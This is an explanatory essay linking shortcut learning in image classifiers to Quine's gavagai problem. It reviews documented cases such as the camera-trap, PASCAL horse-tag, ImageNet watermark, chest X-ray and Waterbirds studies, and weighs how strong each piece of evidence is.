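# Background and context shortcuts in image classification as cases of the gavagai problem

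## Pointing, naming and the gavagai problem

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label for it, such as "cow" or "camel". Its developers collect pictures that people have already labelled, and an algorithm adjusts the program until its labels mostly match the people's. The program therefore learns the meaning of "cow" only from examples, with no written description of what a cow looks like, and examples can be misleading. Cows usually stand on grass. If nearly every picture labelled "cow" shows both an animal and a meadow, a program that responds to the meadow will do about as well as one that responds to the animal. Researchers have found many classifiers that rely on the background in this way.

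In 1960 the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The linguist can't tell from this whether the word means the rabbit or something else that is present whenever a rabbit is. Some writers on machine learning have since applied the example to classifiers. People who label a picture "cow" mean the animal, so the animal is the label's "intended referent". The properties of the animal that they want the classifier to use, such as the shape of its head, are called "core features".

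### How a classifier gets its labels

Unlike sorting a list of numbers, recognising a cat has no obvious algorithm that a programmer could hard-code. The alternative, which Johnson (2019) describes in a University of Michigan lecture, is to collect labelled images, train a classifier on them, and evaluate it on new images.

The classifier is usually a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic operations with many adjustable numbers, called weights. For each training image, the network turns the pixel values into a score for every possible label, and a formula measures the error by comparing these scores with the label a person gave. The training algorithm then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and it goes through the whole collection many times. This ordinary training is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM) because it minimises the average error on the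 training images. The error depends only on the network's output, so a correct "cow" based on the grass lowers it just as well as one based on the hooves.

Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, describe the same gap in terms of functions. The function a developer intends would label any cow correctly in any setting, but the developer cannot write it out. Training instead searches for an approximation that fits the examples. Infinitely many functions fit a fixed set of examples perfectly, and the developer has only limited control over which one the algorithm finds.

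To check a classifier, developers usually shuffle the collection of images before training, set part of it aside, and afterwards measure how often the classifier labels these held-out images correctly. This catches a network that has merely memorised its training pictures, but not one that relies on grass to identify cows, because shuffling puts the same mixture of scenes into both parts. Suppose that 95% of the cows in a collection stand on grass and 95% of the camels on sand. A program that classifies the images by the ground alone will score about 95% on both the training and the held-out images. A program that classifies them by the animals alone, but gets the one picture in twenty that is too blurred or too dark wrong, will also score about 95% on both.

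Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, built a miniature version of the problem. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: go by the shape, go by the position, or count the white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. All three also work on held-out pictures made the same way. When the researchers moved the shapes to new positions, the network did no better than random guessing, so it had learned the position. People would normally go by shape, but the training pictures fit all three rules equally well.

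Geirhos and colleagues used "shortcut" for this kind of decision rule, which does well on the standard test but fails when conditions change. Others now use the word for the cue itself. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) defines shortcuts as features that predict the label in training but stop predicting it when the conditions of use change. In this sense, the shortcut for "cow" is the grass, which predicts the label in the training pictures but is not what the label means.

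The link between the label and the shortcut is called a spurious correlation, a term that machine learning uses differently from statistics. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if neither thing causes the other. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and bright nights, which go together because both depend on the moon. That correlation is stable, and someone might predict the tides fairly well from the brightness of the night. When Bell and Wang reviewed 65 machine-learning papers on spurious correlations, they found very few that relied on a causal definition. Researchers mostly called a correlation spurious because of how it affected the model's behaviour, for instance because the model then failed on new data. For image classifiers, a spurious correlation is in practice a link between a label and a shortcut that holds in the training images and can fail elsewhere. Cows do stand on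 grass most of the time, and the problem is that this regularity doesn't match what the developer wanted the label to mean.

### Pointing at a pencil and at a rabbit

Giving a program labelled pictures resembles teaching a word by pointing at something and saying its name, which philosophers call ostensive definition. In the *Blue Book*, a set of lecture notes from the 1930s, Wittgenstein contrasted this with verbal definition, which explains a word using other words and so, in a sense, gets the learner no further. Pointing seems to connect words to the world, but the learner can still misunderstand what is meant. Wittgenstein imagined someone pointing to a pencil and saying "this is tove". The listener may take "tove" to mean "pencil", but the gesture fits "round", "wood", "one" and "hard" just as well.

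In another example, Wittgenstein finds out which meaning a listener has settled on by looking at what the listener does next. If we show people a banjo, tell them its name, and ask them to pick a banjo out of a group of things, those who come back with some other stringed instrument have taken "banjo" to mean "stringed instrument". But the test depends on what is in the group. If it holds one banjo and a few pencils, a listener with the wrong meaning will still pick the banjo. Testing a classifier on held-out images from its training collection has the same weakness.

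Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, discusses "tove" and "gavagai" together and calls labelling images for a machine an ostensive approach par excellence. The description fits, except that Wittgenstein, in the *Philosophical Investigations*, did not use the term "ostensive definition" for a teacher pointing at things and naming them for a small child. He called this training instead, because the child cannot yet ask what something is called. A classifier under ordinary training is in the same position, since it cannot ask whether the label was for the animal or the field.

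Quine's linguist can ask. Quine (1960), in *Word and Object*, wanted to know how much of a language an outsider could recover from behaviour alone, so he took away every aid: no interpreter, no related language, no shared culture. A rabbit scurries by, the native speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess. Waiting for more remarks of this kind will not get the linguist very far. Suppose the language has three one-word sentences that in fact mean "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit". The speaker offers only one of them at a time, so the occasions on which the linguist hears each word never overlap, and nothing shows that the speaker would have accepted "Animal" on every occasion that drew the remark "Rabbit". The linguist therefore has to try the words out. In one situation after another the linguist asks "Gavagai?" and notes whether the speaker assents, dissents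 or does neither. (Even the signs for yes and no have to be guessed first and then checked against how well the guess works.)

A speaker's assent and dissent give the linguist the same kind of feedback that the labels "cow" and "not cow" give a classifier. But the linguist can choose the situations in which to ask. A linguist who suspects that "gavagai" means "white" can wait for a brown rabbit and ask again, while a network in ordinary training is given whatever pictures its developers happened to collect.

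Quine concluded from the scene that no possible evidence from a speaker's behaviour settles what "gavagai" refers to, a thesis philosophers call the indeterminacy of reference. This is a stronger claim than gavagai ambiguity, which means only that the examples shown for a word fit several meanings. More examples may rule out some of those meanings.

Children face the modest version of the problem every day. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Words and Their Meanings*, a lecture on language acquisition, lists some of what a child might take "gavagai" to mean, including the rabbit's ear, dinner, and a thing that hops. It then raises the question of whether the problem is serious for a learner who hears the word more than once. The lecture describes an experiment by Smith and Yu in which infants of 12 to 14 months saw two coloured shapes at a time and heard two made-up words, with no hint as to which word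 went with which shape. The pairs changed over 30 such trials. Afterwards the infants tended to look at the right shape when they heard its word, although they did better with some words than others. They could learn this because the pairs changed. If two of the shapes had only ever appeared together, with the same two words, the infants could not have learned which word went with which shape, however many trials they saw. Many photograph collections come close to this situation with cows and grass, which usually appear together.

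People also bring assumptions to the task. As *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013) recounts, Quine granted that a working linguist will translate "gavagai" as "rabbit" without much hesitation, following the maxim that a short word probably names a lasting thing that moves as one piece against its surroundings. A still photograph shows no movement, and ordinary training does not give a classifier this maxim. Geirhos and colleagues point out that data alone rarely constrain a model enough, so some assumptions have to come from elsewhere, such as the network's design. In their star-and-moon task, a convolutional network, another standard design, could not have used position as a shortcut.

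### Ruling meanings out

In *What Makes a Gavagai?*, Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima (2026) give an exact rule for how much more evidence it would take to work out the meaning in a simplified case. They wrote it for their Gavagai Benchmark, which tests whether vision-language models (models trained on images together with text) can work out a new concept from one positive example and a few negative ones. They treat images and meanings as sets of attributes, and an image falls under a meaning if it has all of that meaning's attributes.

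After one positive image, the label could mean any attribute in that image, or any combination of them. A negative image rules out every candidate meaning whose attributes all appear in it, because the image would have been positive if the label had that meaning. Another positive image rules out every candidate that includes an attribute missing from that image.

For simplicity, we assume that a photograph of a cow on grass has only two attributes, "cow" and "grass". The word "cow" could then mean {cow}, {grass} or {cow, grass}, where the last means a cow standing on grass. The table adds more images one at a time.

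| Image | Label | Candidates that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | cow | {cow}, {grass}, {cow, grass} |
| A thousand more cows on grass | cow | {cow}, {grass}, {cow, grass} |
| Camel on sand | not cow | {cow}, {grass}, {cow, grass} |
| Empty meadow | not cow | {cow}, {cow, grass} |
| Cow on a beach | cow | {cow} |

The thousand extra pictures of cows don't narrow down the meaning of "cow", because they have the same attributes as the first. The camel picture doesn't help either, because it contains none of the things "cow" might refer to. So no number of pictures of cows in pastures and camels in deserts can settle what "cow" means.

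The empty meadow rules out {grass} but not {cow, grass}. No negative image can rule out {cow, grass}, because it would have to contain both a cow and grass, and then the label "not cow" would be wrong. Only an image of a cow away from grass can do it. The beach picture rules out both candidates that contain grass, and would have done so without the meadow. An image that shows the object without its usual shortcut, as the beach picture does, is called an exception here. Research papers tend to call it a "bias-conflicting example", as *Mind the Tail* (2026) does.

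The rule also explains why a test on held-out images can fail to show which candidate a classifier has learned. Ogata and colleagues point out that a learner need not narrow the candidates to one, provided that all the remaining ones give the same labels to the images it will have to classify. {cow}, {grass} and {cow, grass} give the same labels to images of cows in pastures and camels in deserts, so all three get perfect scores on a test made up of such images. Their labels differ only on images that break this pattern.

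Real photographs have many attributes, and an image with 20 of them has 1,048,575 candidate meanings. An exception, such as a cow on a beach, rules out only the cues that it separates from the object. If the cow in the pasture and the cow on the beach were both photographed in daylight, {cow, daylight} remains a candidate until a picture of a cow at night rules it out. The benchmark leaves this problem out. Its artificial images have varied backgrounds, so that none goes with a particular animal shape, and its photographs of real species have their backgrounds blacked out. The cow on grass example applies the benchmark's rule but is not one of its experiments.

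A real network differs from the rule more fundamentally, because it weighs cues by degree and can use all of them at once instead of striking candidates off a list. Alavi analyses a simplified linear classifier that makes this easy to follow. It labels an image correctly if the weight of the core feature plus the weights of the shortcuts that agree with the true label is greater than the total weight of the shortcuts that disagree. In one version of the model, which assumes that the cues vary independently within each label, the weight of a cue is ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of training images in which the cue agrees with the label.

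Suppose the animal's visible features point to the right label in 90% of the training images and the ground does so in 95%. The animal then has a weight of about 2.2 and the ground a weight of about 2.9. A cow on grass gets a total of 5.1 and the correct label. A cow on a beach gets 2.2 minus 2.9, or -0.7, and the classifier calls it a camel. If the ground agreed with the label in only 80% of the images, its weight would drop to 1.4 and the classifier would label the cow on the beach correctly, though by a smaller margin than a cow on grass. Under the elimination rule, a single cow on a beach was enough to rule out the grass, but the weighted classifier still follows the ground when the two cues conflict, even though the ground points to the wrong label in one training image in twenty.

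## Documented cases of labels attached to the wrong thing

The weighted classifier described above labels a cow on a beach as a camel. Researchers have reported similar mistakes in real classifiers for years, but some of the most famous reports are much weaker evidence than people tend to assume. One is based on three photographs. In another, the researchers introduced the shortcut deliberately, and a third describes a classifier that nobody has been able to find.

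### Animals in unfamiliar places

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran three photographs of cows through Clarifai, a commercial tagging service, and reported the five highest-scoring labels for each. For a cow on an Alpine pasture, the service returned "cow", "pasture" and "grass", each with a confidence of 0.99, followed by "no person" and "mammal". For a cow on a beach, it returned "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore", with no animal among them. The labels for the third photograph, also taken by the water, included "mammal" but not "cow".

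Beery and colleagues use the pictures as an illustration and call this kind of evidence anecdotal. The photographs presumably differ in more than the ground, for example in the size and pose of the cows. The list also stops at five labels, so "cow" may have been sixth. Even if taken at face value, the two seaside pictures are evidence only against the candidate {cow}. Separating {grass} from {cow, grass} would also have required testing the service on a picture of an empty meadow.

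The main experiment in the same paper is much better controlled. It uses camera traps, which are cameras that ecologists fix in one spot in the wild and that heat or movement sets off. All the pictures from one camera have nearly the same background, and no photographer chooses the scene. Beery and colleagues took 57,868 images from 20 such cameras in the American Southwest, covering 15 kinds of animal. They trained a standard network on pictures from ten of the cameras. Then they tested it on pictures that the same ten cameras had taken on other days, and on pictures from nine cameras that had contributed nothing to the training. (They used the last camera for tuning.)

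The network mislabelled 19.06% of the animals at the known sites and 41.04% at the new ones. All the sites were in the same region, and the mix of species was similar enough that it probably doesn't explain the gap. A few blurred frames don't explain it either. The cameras take pictures in short bursts, and when the researchers counted a burst as correct if the network got any frame right, the error still nearly doubled, from 14.92% at the known sites to 28.69% at the new ones.

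To test how a classifier performs without most of the background, Beery and colleagues cropped the images to boxes that people had drawn around the animals, then trained and tested a classifier on the crops.

| Input | Error at known sites | Error at new sites | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.06% | 41.04% | 21.98 points |
| Cropped animal | 8.14% | 19.56% | 11.42 points |

Cropping removed about half of the gap in error between new and known sites. Scenery outside the box therefore explains at most roughly half of the gap, and possibly less, because cropping also makes the animal bigger. The network uses images of 299 by 299 pixels, and a distant coyote in a full frame becomes tiny at that size. This would explain why the error also fell by more than half at the known sites, where the background hadn't changed. In relative terms the gap grew, with error at new sites 115% higher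 than at known sites for whole images and 140% higher for cropped ones. Some background remains inside each box, but the sites also differ in lighting and camera type, with some using infrared and others a white flash. The experiment is good evidence that the classifiers depended on the location, including but not limited to its background.

Newer models still have trouble at some sites. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested BioCLIP 2, a vision-language model that can name more than 800,000 species, at 546 camera traps. They gave it the list of species to expect at each site but did not train it on the site's pictures. Its accuracy, averaged over species and over time, was above 90% at 161 of the cameras and between 50% and 80% at another 162.

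Training the model further on a camera's own earlier pictures often made it worse at labelling the later ones. In a sample of 20 cameras, average accuracy fell from 75.8% to 53.2%. Jeon and colleagues give two main reasons. Some species had very few training pictures, and both the animals and the background change over the months even though the camera stays put. With a training method that allowed for rare species, accuracy rose to 82.2%. The study does not measure how much of the remaining error comes from the background alone.

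### A planted shortcut and a legend

A well-known classifier told huskies from wolves by the snow in the picture. Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) state in *Why Should I Trust You?* that they deliberately trained it to be a bad classifier, which they used in an experiment on human judgement. They picked 20 training pictures by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier had little else to distinguish the animals by, because its inputs came from an early layer of a pretrained network, and early layers mostly respond to simple features such as edges and patches of colour. On 60 further pictures, it answered "wolf" if there was snow or a light area at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal's colour, position or pose.

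"Why Should I Trust You?" (Ribeiro et al., 2016) describes a test of whether people would notice that a classifier was using snow to tell wolves from huskies. The subjects were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Each student saw ten pictures with the classifier's answers. Eight answers were right, but the classifier called a wolf without snow a husky and a husky on snow a wolf. Ten of the 27 students trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. The students then saw the same pictures again, together with the parts of each picture that had most influenced the answer. This time 3 students trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned the snow.

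No comparison group looked at the pictures twice without this extra information, so some of the change may have come from seeing them a second time. In the first round, more than half of the group didn't mention the snow, even though they had training in the subject and both mistakes suggested that the classifier was relying on it.

In the wolf and husky experiment, every training picture of a wolf had snow in it and no picture of a husky did. Even a person learning the two words from those 20 pictures couldn't have ruled out snow as the difference. Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, cite the experiment as showing that "current deep neural networks" tell wolves from huskies mainly by the snow. It doesn't show this, because it did not test ordinary networks on ordinary pictures.

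In an older and even less well-documented story, an army trains a neural network to spot tanks among trees. The network does perfectly on held-out photographs but fails on new ones. Someone then notices that all the tank pictures were taken on a sunny day and all the others on a cloudy one. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, the essayist Gwern collected versions of the story going back to 1992 and looked for the original experiment. The versions differ on the decade, the country, the number of photographs and whether the tanks were hidden, and in some the sunny photographs are the ones without tanks. None of the versions leads to a firsthand report.

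Gwern thinks the legend probably grew out of a question from the audience. In a 2013 email, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled attending a talk, some 50 years earlier, on a network that could detect tanks. He had suggested that the network was only telling bright pictures from dim ones. He doesn't mention anyone checking. Gwern links the talk to Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who published a paper in 1964 on recognising tanks in aerial photographs. Reports from their project describe a processing step that removes differences in overall brightness, so if this was the system Fredkin heard about, it probably couldn't have failed in the way the story claims. The US Army classified the final reports, which may be why no correction ever appeared.

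Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, two critics of artificial intelligence, published the most widely spread version of the tank story in 1992. They pointed out that instead of saying such a network had failed to generalise, we could just as well say that it had been "acting on a different definition" of the category all along, and that the new pictures had revealed the difference. This is the same ambiguity as in the gavagai problem, and the point holds whether or not the story is true.

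### A source tag and a watermark

The horse pictures in PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs in 20 categories on which research groups used to compete, contained a shortcut that got there by accident. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compares two classifiers on the 2007 edition, which has 9,963 images. One was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small local patterns in an image and weighs the resulting statistics. They scored almost equally on horses, with 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier.

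Heatmaps, which colour each part of an image by its influence on the answer, showed that the network relied mostly on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier relied mostly on the bottom left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a line of text naming the source, either in that corner or along the bottom. According to Samek and Müller, the images came from Flickr, where horse pictures very often carried a copyright mark. Neither the organisers nor the competitors had noticed the text in years of use. Testing on held-out images could not expose the problem, because those images had the same kind of text.

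Lapuschkin and colleagues then tried edits, which are changes to an image that alter a suspected shortcut but should leave the correct label unchanged. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's answer stayed virtually the same. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's answer switched from "car" to "horse". Only the tag had changed, so this is very direct evidence that the classifier relied on it. The edits concern individual pictures, but the heatmaps averaged over all the horse images also highlight the bottom of the picture and its left corner.

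Four-fifths of the horse pictures have no tag, so the classifier can't have relied on the tag alone. When Lapuschkin and colleagues sorted the heatmaps into groups, they found that it identified "horse" from a horse with its rider, a tag, or the hurdles and other equipment of a riding competition. It had learned something closer to "horse or tag or hurdle", where one strong cue alone is enough.

The same classifier recognised boats mainly by the water below them. It labelled a picture of a shipwreck on land "aeroplane", but the network still found evidence for a boat in the wreck's outline. The researchers offer two explanations for the difference. The Fisher vector classifier divides each image into fixed areas and keeps separate statistics for each, which makes it easy to put a large weight on one corner. The network had first trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection that includes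 zebras and a label for sorrel horses, so it already had useful features for horses before it trained on the tagged pictures.

The network had learned its own shortcut, though, and treated bands of plain blue at the edge of an image as a sign of an aeroplane. It needed square images, so the researchers had filled out the oblong photographs by repeating the pixels along the edge, which usually produced such bands in photographs of aeroplanes. Changing the way they filled the edges strongly affected the network's answers. The researchers had looked through heatmaps for all 20 categories without noticing the shortcut, and found it only when they had a program sort the heatmaps of the whole collection.

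Gwern doubts that shortcuts are a serious problem in practice, partly because of results like the network's good behaviour on horses. ImageNet has over a million pictures in 1,000 categories, taken by many people with many cameras. A shortcut that helps with one category won't help with most of the others, so training on such a collection should favour features of the objects themselves. Gwern adds that classifiers usually lose some accuracy on a new collection without collapsing. In a 2011 study by Torralba and Efros, for example, a car classifier trained on ImageNet fell from 57% to 36% when tested on PASCAL's cars.

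One shortcut in ImageNet is a watermark. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, noticed that many of the training pictures for "carton" (a cardboard box) have Chinese characters printed across the middle. The characters give the name of a carton factory or of someone to contact there, so the pictures probably come from sellers' web pages. To test whether classifiers use the watermark, the researchers laid a similar transparent one over every image in ImageNet's held-out validation set and called the result ImageNet-W. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used network, fell from 76.1% on the original images to 49.4% on ImageNet-W.

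That usually quoted drop of 26.7 points overstates how many images were misclassified as cartons. The average probability that ResNet-50 gave to "carton" rose by only 7.56 percentage points, which suggests that a minority of the new mistakes were cartons. Some of the other mistakes may have occurred simply because there was writing across the middle of the object.

ResNet-50's accuracy on pictures of real cartons was 48% without the watermark, and adding the watermark raised it by 40 points. Writing across a box should make the box harder to recognise, so the improvement is difficult to explain unless the network treats the writing as a sign of a carton.

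None of the original validation pictures of cartons had a watermark, so they were all exceptions to the link between watermarks and cartons. The problem therefore showed up in the ordinary test, where the score was 48% on cartons and 76% overall. But a low score on one label in a thousand is easy to miss, and it doesn't identify the cause.

Larger models were less affected by the watermark but still used it as a shortcut. Across all the models that Li and colleagues list, the watermark lowered overall accuracy by 10.7 points on average and raised accuracy on cartons by 26.7. CLIP, a vision-language model that they tested without training it on ImageNet, lost only 3.6 to 4.9 points overall but still gained 12 to 16 on cartons. Two of the three CLIP versions had been trained on LAION, collections of 400 million to 2 billion web images that also contain watermarked cartons. Training on a larger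 sample of the web can therefore reintroduce the same spurious correlation.

In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) added random strings of Chinese characters, Latin letters, Hindi characters or digits to 998 ImageNet pictures and ran them through 20 networks. Chinese characters had by far the strongest effect, and they raised the scores of labels that have nothing to do with text, such as "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe". With the other strings, the most affected labels were ones like "web site" and "book jacket", whose pictures would be expected to contain writing. This difference makes it unlikely that the networks were reacting to writing in general. In GoogLeNet, one of the 20 networks, Bykov and colleagues counted up to 285 of the 1,000 labels as sensitive to the Chinese characters.

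### Things that often appear together

People often photograph hummingbirds at feeders. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, found a feeder in 15% of ImageNet's training pictures of hummingbirds and part of one in another 15%. They then collected photographs of feeders without hummingbirds, and four different ImageNet classifiers labelled them "hummingbird". Some of these feeders had bees on them, and the classifiers still labelled them "hummingbird", although "bee" is also an ImageNet label. The classifiers also labelled walls with graffiti "freight car", and eucalyptus and other plants "koala".

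These photographs, like the empty meadow that was missing from the cow example, show the shortcut without the object. They contain a feeder but no hummingbird, and the classifiers still label them "hummingbird". The classifiers also recognise hummingbirds in pictures with no feeder, so they have learned something close to "hummingbird or feeder". Neuhaus and colleagues call a shortcut harmful if it is enough to trigger the label when the object is absent. An ordinary test is unlikely to reveal this mistake, because ImageNet has no category for bird feeders and few of its test images show a feeder without a bird.

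The problem is easier to see when two labels share a cue. Jets of water appear in ImageNet's pictures of both fireboats and fountains, but more often in those of fireboats. As a result, classifiers trained on ImageNet label many fountains as fireboats.

For each of the 1,000 labels, Neuhaus and colleagues split the score into components and examined the ten most promising. A researcher looked at the training pictures that raised each component most, along with an image that a computer had generated to raise it further. If these mainly showed something other than the labelled object, the researcher marked the component as spurious. The search took about 13 hours. After a second person checked the results, there were 322 spurious components across 230 labels.

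The researchers built a test set called Spurious ImageNet for 100 of these features, with 75 real photographs per feature that show it without the object. They score how well a classifier separates these photographs from pictures of the object, using a measure called the AUC. For hummingbirds, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen picture of a hummingbird gets a higher "hummingbird" score than a randomly chosen picture of a feeder. A perfect classifier would get 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

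Classifiers trained only on the 1,000 ImageNet labels had average scores between 0.630 and 0.882. Those first trained on a larger version of ImageNet, with about 21,000 labels, had average scores between 0.893 and 0.921. The larger version includes the labels "bird feeder" and "eucalyptus", which may partly explain the improvement, because a picture labelled "bird feeder" is direct evidence that a feeder is not a hummingbird. The larger version also has many more pictures, so the comparison doesn't prove that the extra labels helped.

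We can't tell from the test set how often a classifier would mistake a feeder for a hummingbird in everyday use, because Neuhaus and colleagues kept only photographs that at least two of four chosen classifiers had misclassified. The lowest score, 0.630, belongs to one of those four, so the selection probably makes that classifier look worse than it would on randomly chosen pictures.

### Chest X-rays from different hospitals

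A classifier meant to attach its label to a disease in X-rays can attach it to the hospital instead. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the Clinical Center of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and a network of hospitals in Indiana. At Mount Sinai 34.2% of the X-rays were positive for pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Anyone who could tell a Mount Sinai X-ray from an NIH one would therefore have a good clue to the diagnosis without looking at the lungs.

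A network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH together had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Its AUC was 0.805 on the Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH X-rays alone, both lower than on the mixture. This can happen only if the network gave X-rays from one hospital higher scores than those from the other. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861 on the mixture.

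Zech and colleagues also varied the link between hospital and disease directly. They assembled sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with the same overall rate of pneumonia. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network did about as well on images from Indiana as on its own test images. When pneumonia was roughly ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the network did better on its own test images but not on those from Indiana.

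How the pneumonia network recognised the hospital is less certain. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to name the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. Its heatmaps highlighted, among other things, the small markers that show which side of the body is which. Because these heatmaps came from the separate network, they don't show that the pneumonia network used the markers. The researchers say they couldn't fully establish which features of the images were responsible.

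DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, tested the markers directly, for a different disease. Early in the pandemic, several groups trained classifiers on COVID-19 X-rays from one collection and negative X-rays from another. DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt such a system with 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. Any consistent difference between the two collections therefore predicted the label perfectly, as a pasture background would if it appeared in every cow photo and no others.

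The system did well on held-out images but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from elsewhere. The researchers then swapped the side markers between positive and negative images. A marker in the style of the positive collection raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and one in the style of the negative collection lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size, as a control, had a significantly smaller effect. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image also raised the odds, because patients in the two collections were positioned differently.

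DeGrave and colleagues trained a second system on better-matched collections, with positive and negative X-rays from the same region of Spain, but it too did much worse on outside images. They also warn that even a good result at a new hospital may depend partly on a shortcut that also works there. For example, some differences in how patients were positioned recurred in both pairs of collections.

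### The cases side by side

In the table, "found" means that the shortcut was in the data without anyone having put it there to be learned.

| Case | Label | Cue actually used | Type of evidence | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow photographs | Cow | Perhaps grass | Found; three photographs and one commercial tagger | Weak |
| Camera traps | 15 kinds of animal | The site, including its background | Found; known sites against new ones, whole images against crops | Strong for the site, moderate for the background |
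| Husky and wolf | Wolf | Snow or a light background | Planted; 20 chosen training pictures, 60 test pictures | Strong for this classifier, none for others |
| Tank detector | Tank | Sunshine or brightness, in most versions | No documented experiment | None |
| PASCAL VOC horses | Horse | Source tag, riding equipment | Found; heatmaps, and edits that remove or add the tag | Strong for the tag |
| ImageNet cartons | Carton | Chinese watermark | Found; watermark added to all validation images, many models | Strong |
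| Feeders, graffiti and plants | Hummingbird, freight car, koala | The accompanying object or scenery | Found; real photographs without the labelled object | Strong that the cue can be enough, unknown how often |
| Pneumonia X-rays | Pneumonia | The hospital | Found; comparison of hospitals and controlled disease rates | Strong for the hospital, weak for the markers |
| COVID-19 X-rays | COVID-19 | Side markers, patient position | Found, in a rebuilt system; edits with a control | Strong |

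## How to test what a label picks out

A classifier that relies on the meadow scores about as well on held-out pictures as one that relies on the cow. To tell the two apart, researchers can paste objects onto new backgrounds, change one suspected cue and see whether the predicted label changes, or compute a heatmap of the parts of the picture that contributed to the prediction. Pasting and editing let researchers choose their test cases, much as Quine's linguist can choose the situations in which to ask a speaker about "gavagai". A heatmap needs no new pictures, but it is harder to interpret.

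### Birds on the wrong background

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a set of recombined pictures called Waterbirds, which many later studies use. They cut the birds out of photographs in CUB, a collection that covers 200 kinds of bird and includes an exact outline of the bird in each photograph, and pasted them onto scenes from another collection, Places. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, puffins and mallards, got the label "waterbird", and all other birds got "landbird". The water scenes show an ocean or a natural lake, and the land scenes show a bamboo or broadleaf forest.

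In the training set, 95% of the birds of each kind have the matching background. The 4,795 images fall into four groups, one for each combination of label and background. Apart from the 56, the numbers below are estimates based on the 95% rule.

| Group | Number of training images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | about 3,500 | 73% |
| Landbirds on water | about 180 | 4% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1% |
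| Waterbirds on water | about 1,060 | 22% |

In the Waterbirds test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water, so even the rare combinations have enough pictures for a reliable measurement. Sagawa and colleagues report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. When they gave a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet ordinary training on Waterbirds, its average accuracy was 97.3% and its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%.

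The problem barely affects the average, which weights each group by its share of the training set. Waterbirds on land make up about 1% of that set, so even a 40% error rate among them lowers the average by less than half a point. A program that used only the background would average 95% and get every waterbird on land wrong, so the network must have used the birds to some extent. It also labelled every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, but it didn't learn a rule that worked reliably on new ones. Under the elimination rule, any one of those 56 images would have ruled out the background.

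Other researchers get different baselines from the same kind of network. *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness* (2022) reports 65.0% accuracy on the worst group after ordinary training, and Alavi reports 74.1%. Training settings matter a great deal. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped ordinary training early, average accuracy was still 93.8%, but accuracy on the worst group fell to 6.7%. We therefore need to compare a new training method with ordinary training under the same settings, rather than with the published 60%.

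Waterbirds also mislabels three landbirds as waterbirds: the Eastern Towhee, the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood Pewee. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) lists all three as "water" but the Green-tailed Towhee as "land". The likely cause is a text search, since the definition of a seabird includes terns, and "Eastern" and "Western" both contain the letters "tern". *Learning Stable Classifiers by Transferring Unstable Features* (2021) includes the same three birds among the 36 "seabirds" in a dataset derived from Waterbirds. With these labels, a meadowlark in front of a forest counts as a waterbird on land, so a network that correctly answers "landbird" loses accuracy in that group.

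*MaskTune* (2022) reports the mislabelled species and also notes that some of the Places scenes already had birds in them, so a picture labelled "landbird" may also show a waterbird. After the researchers removed such pictures by hand and corrected the labels, ordinary training reached 80.8% on the worst group. The paper compares this with the original 60%, but Alavi's 74.1% suggests that different training settings could explain much of the improvement.

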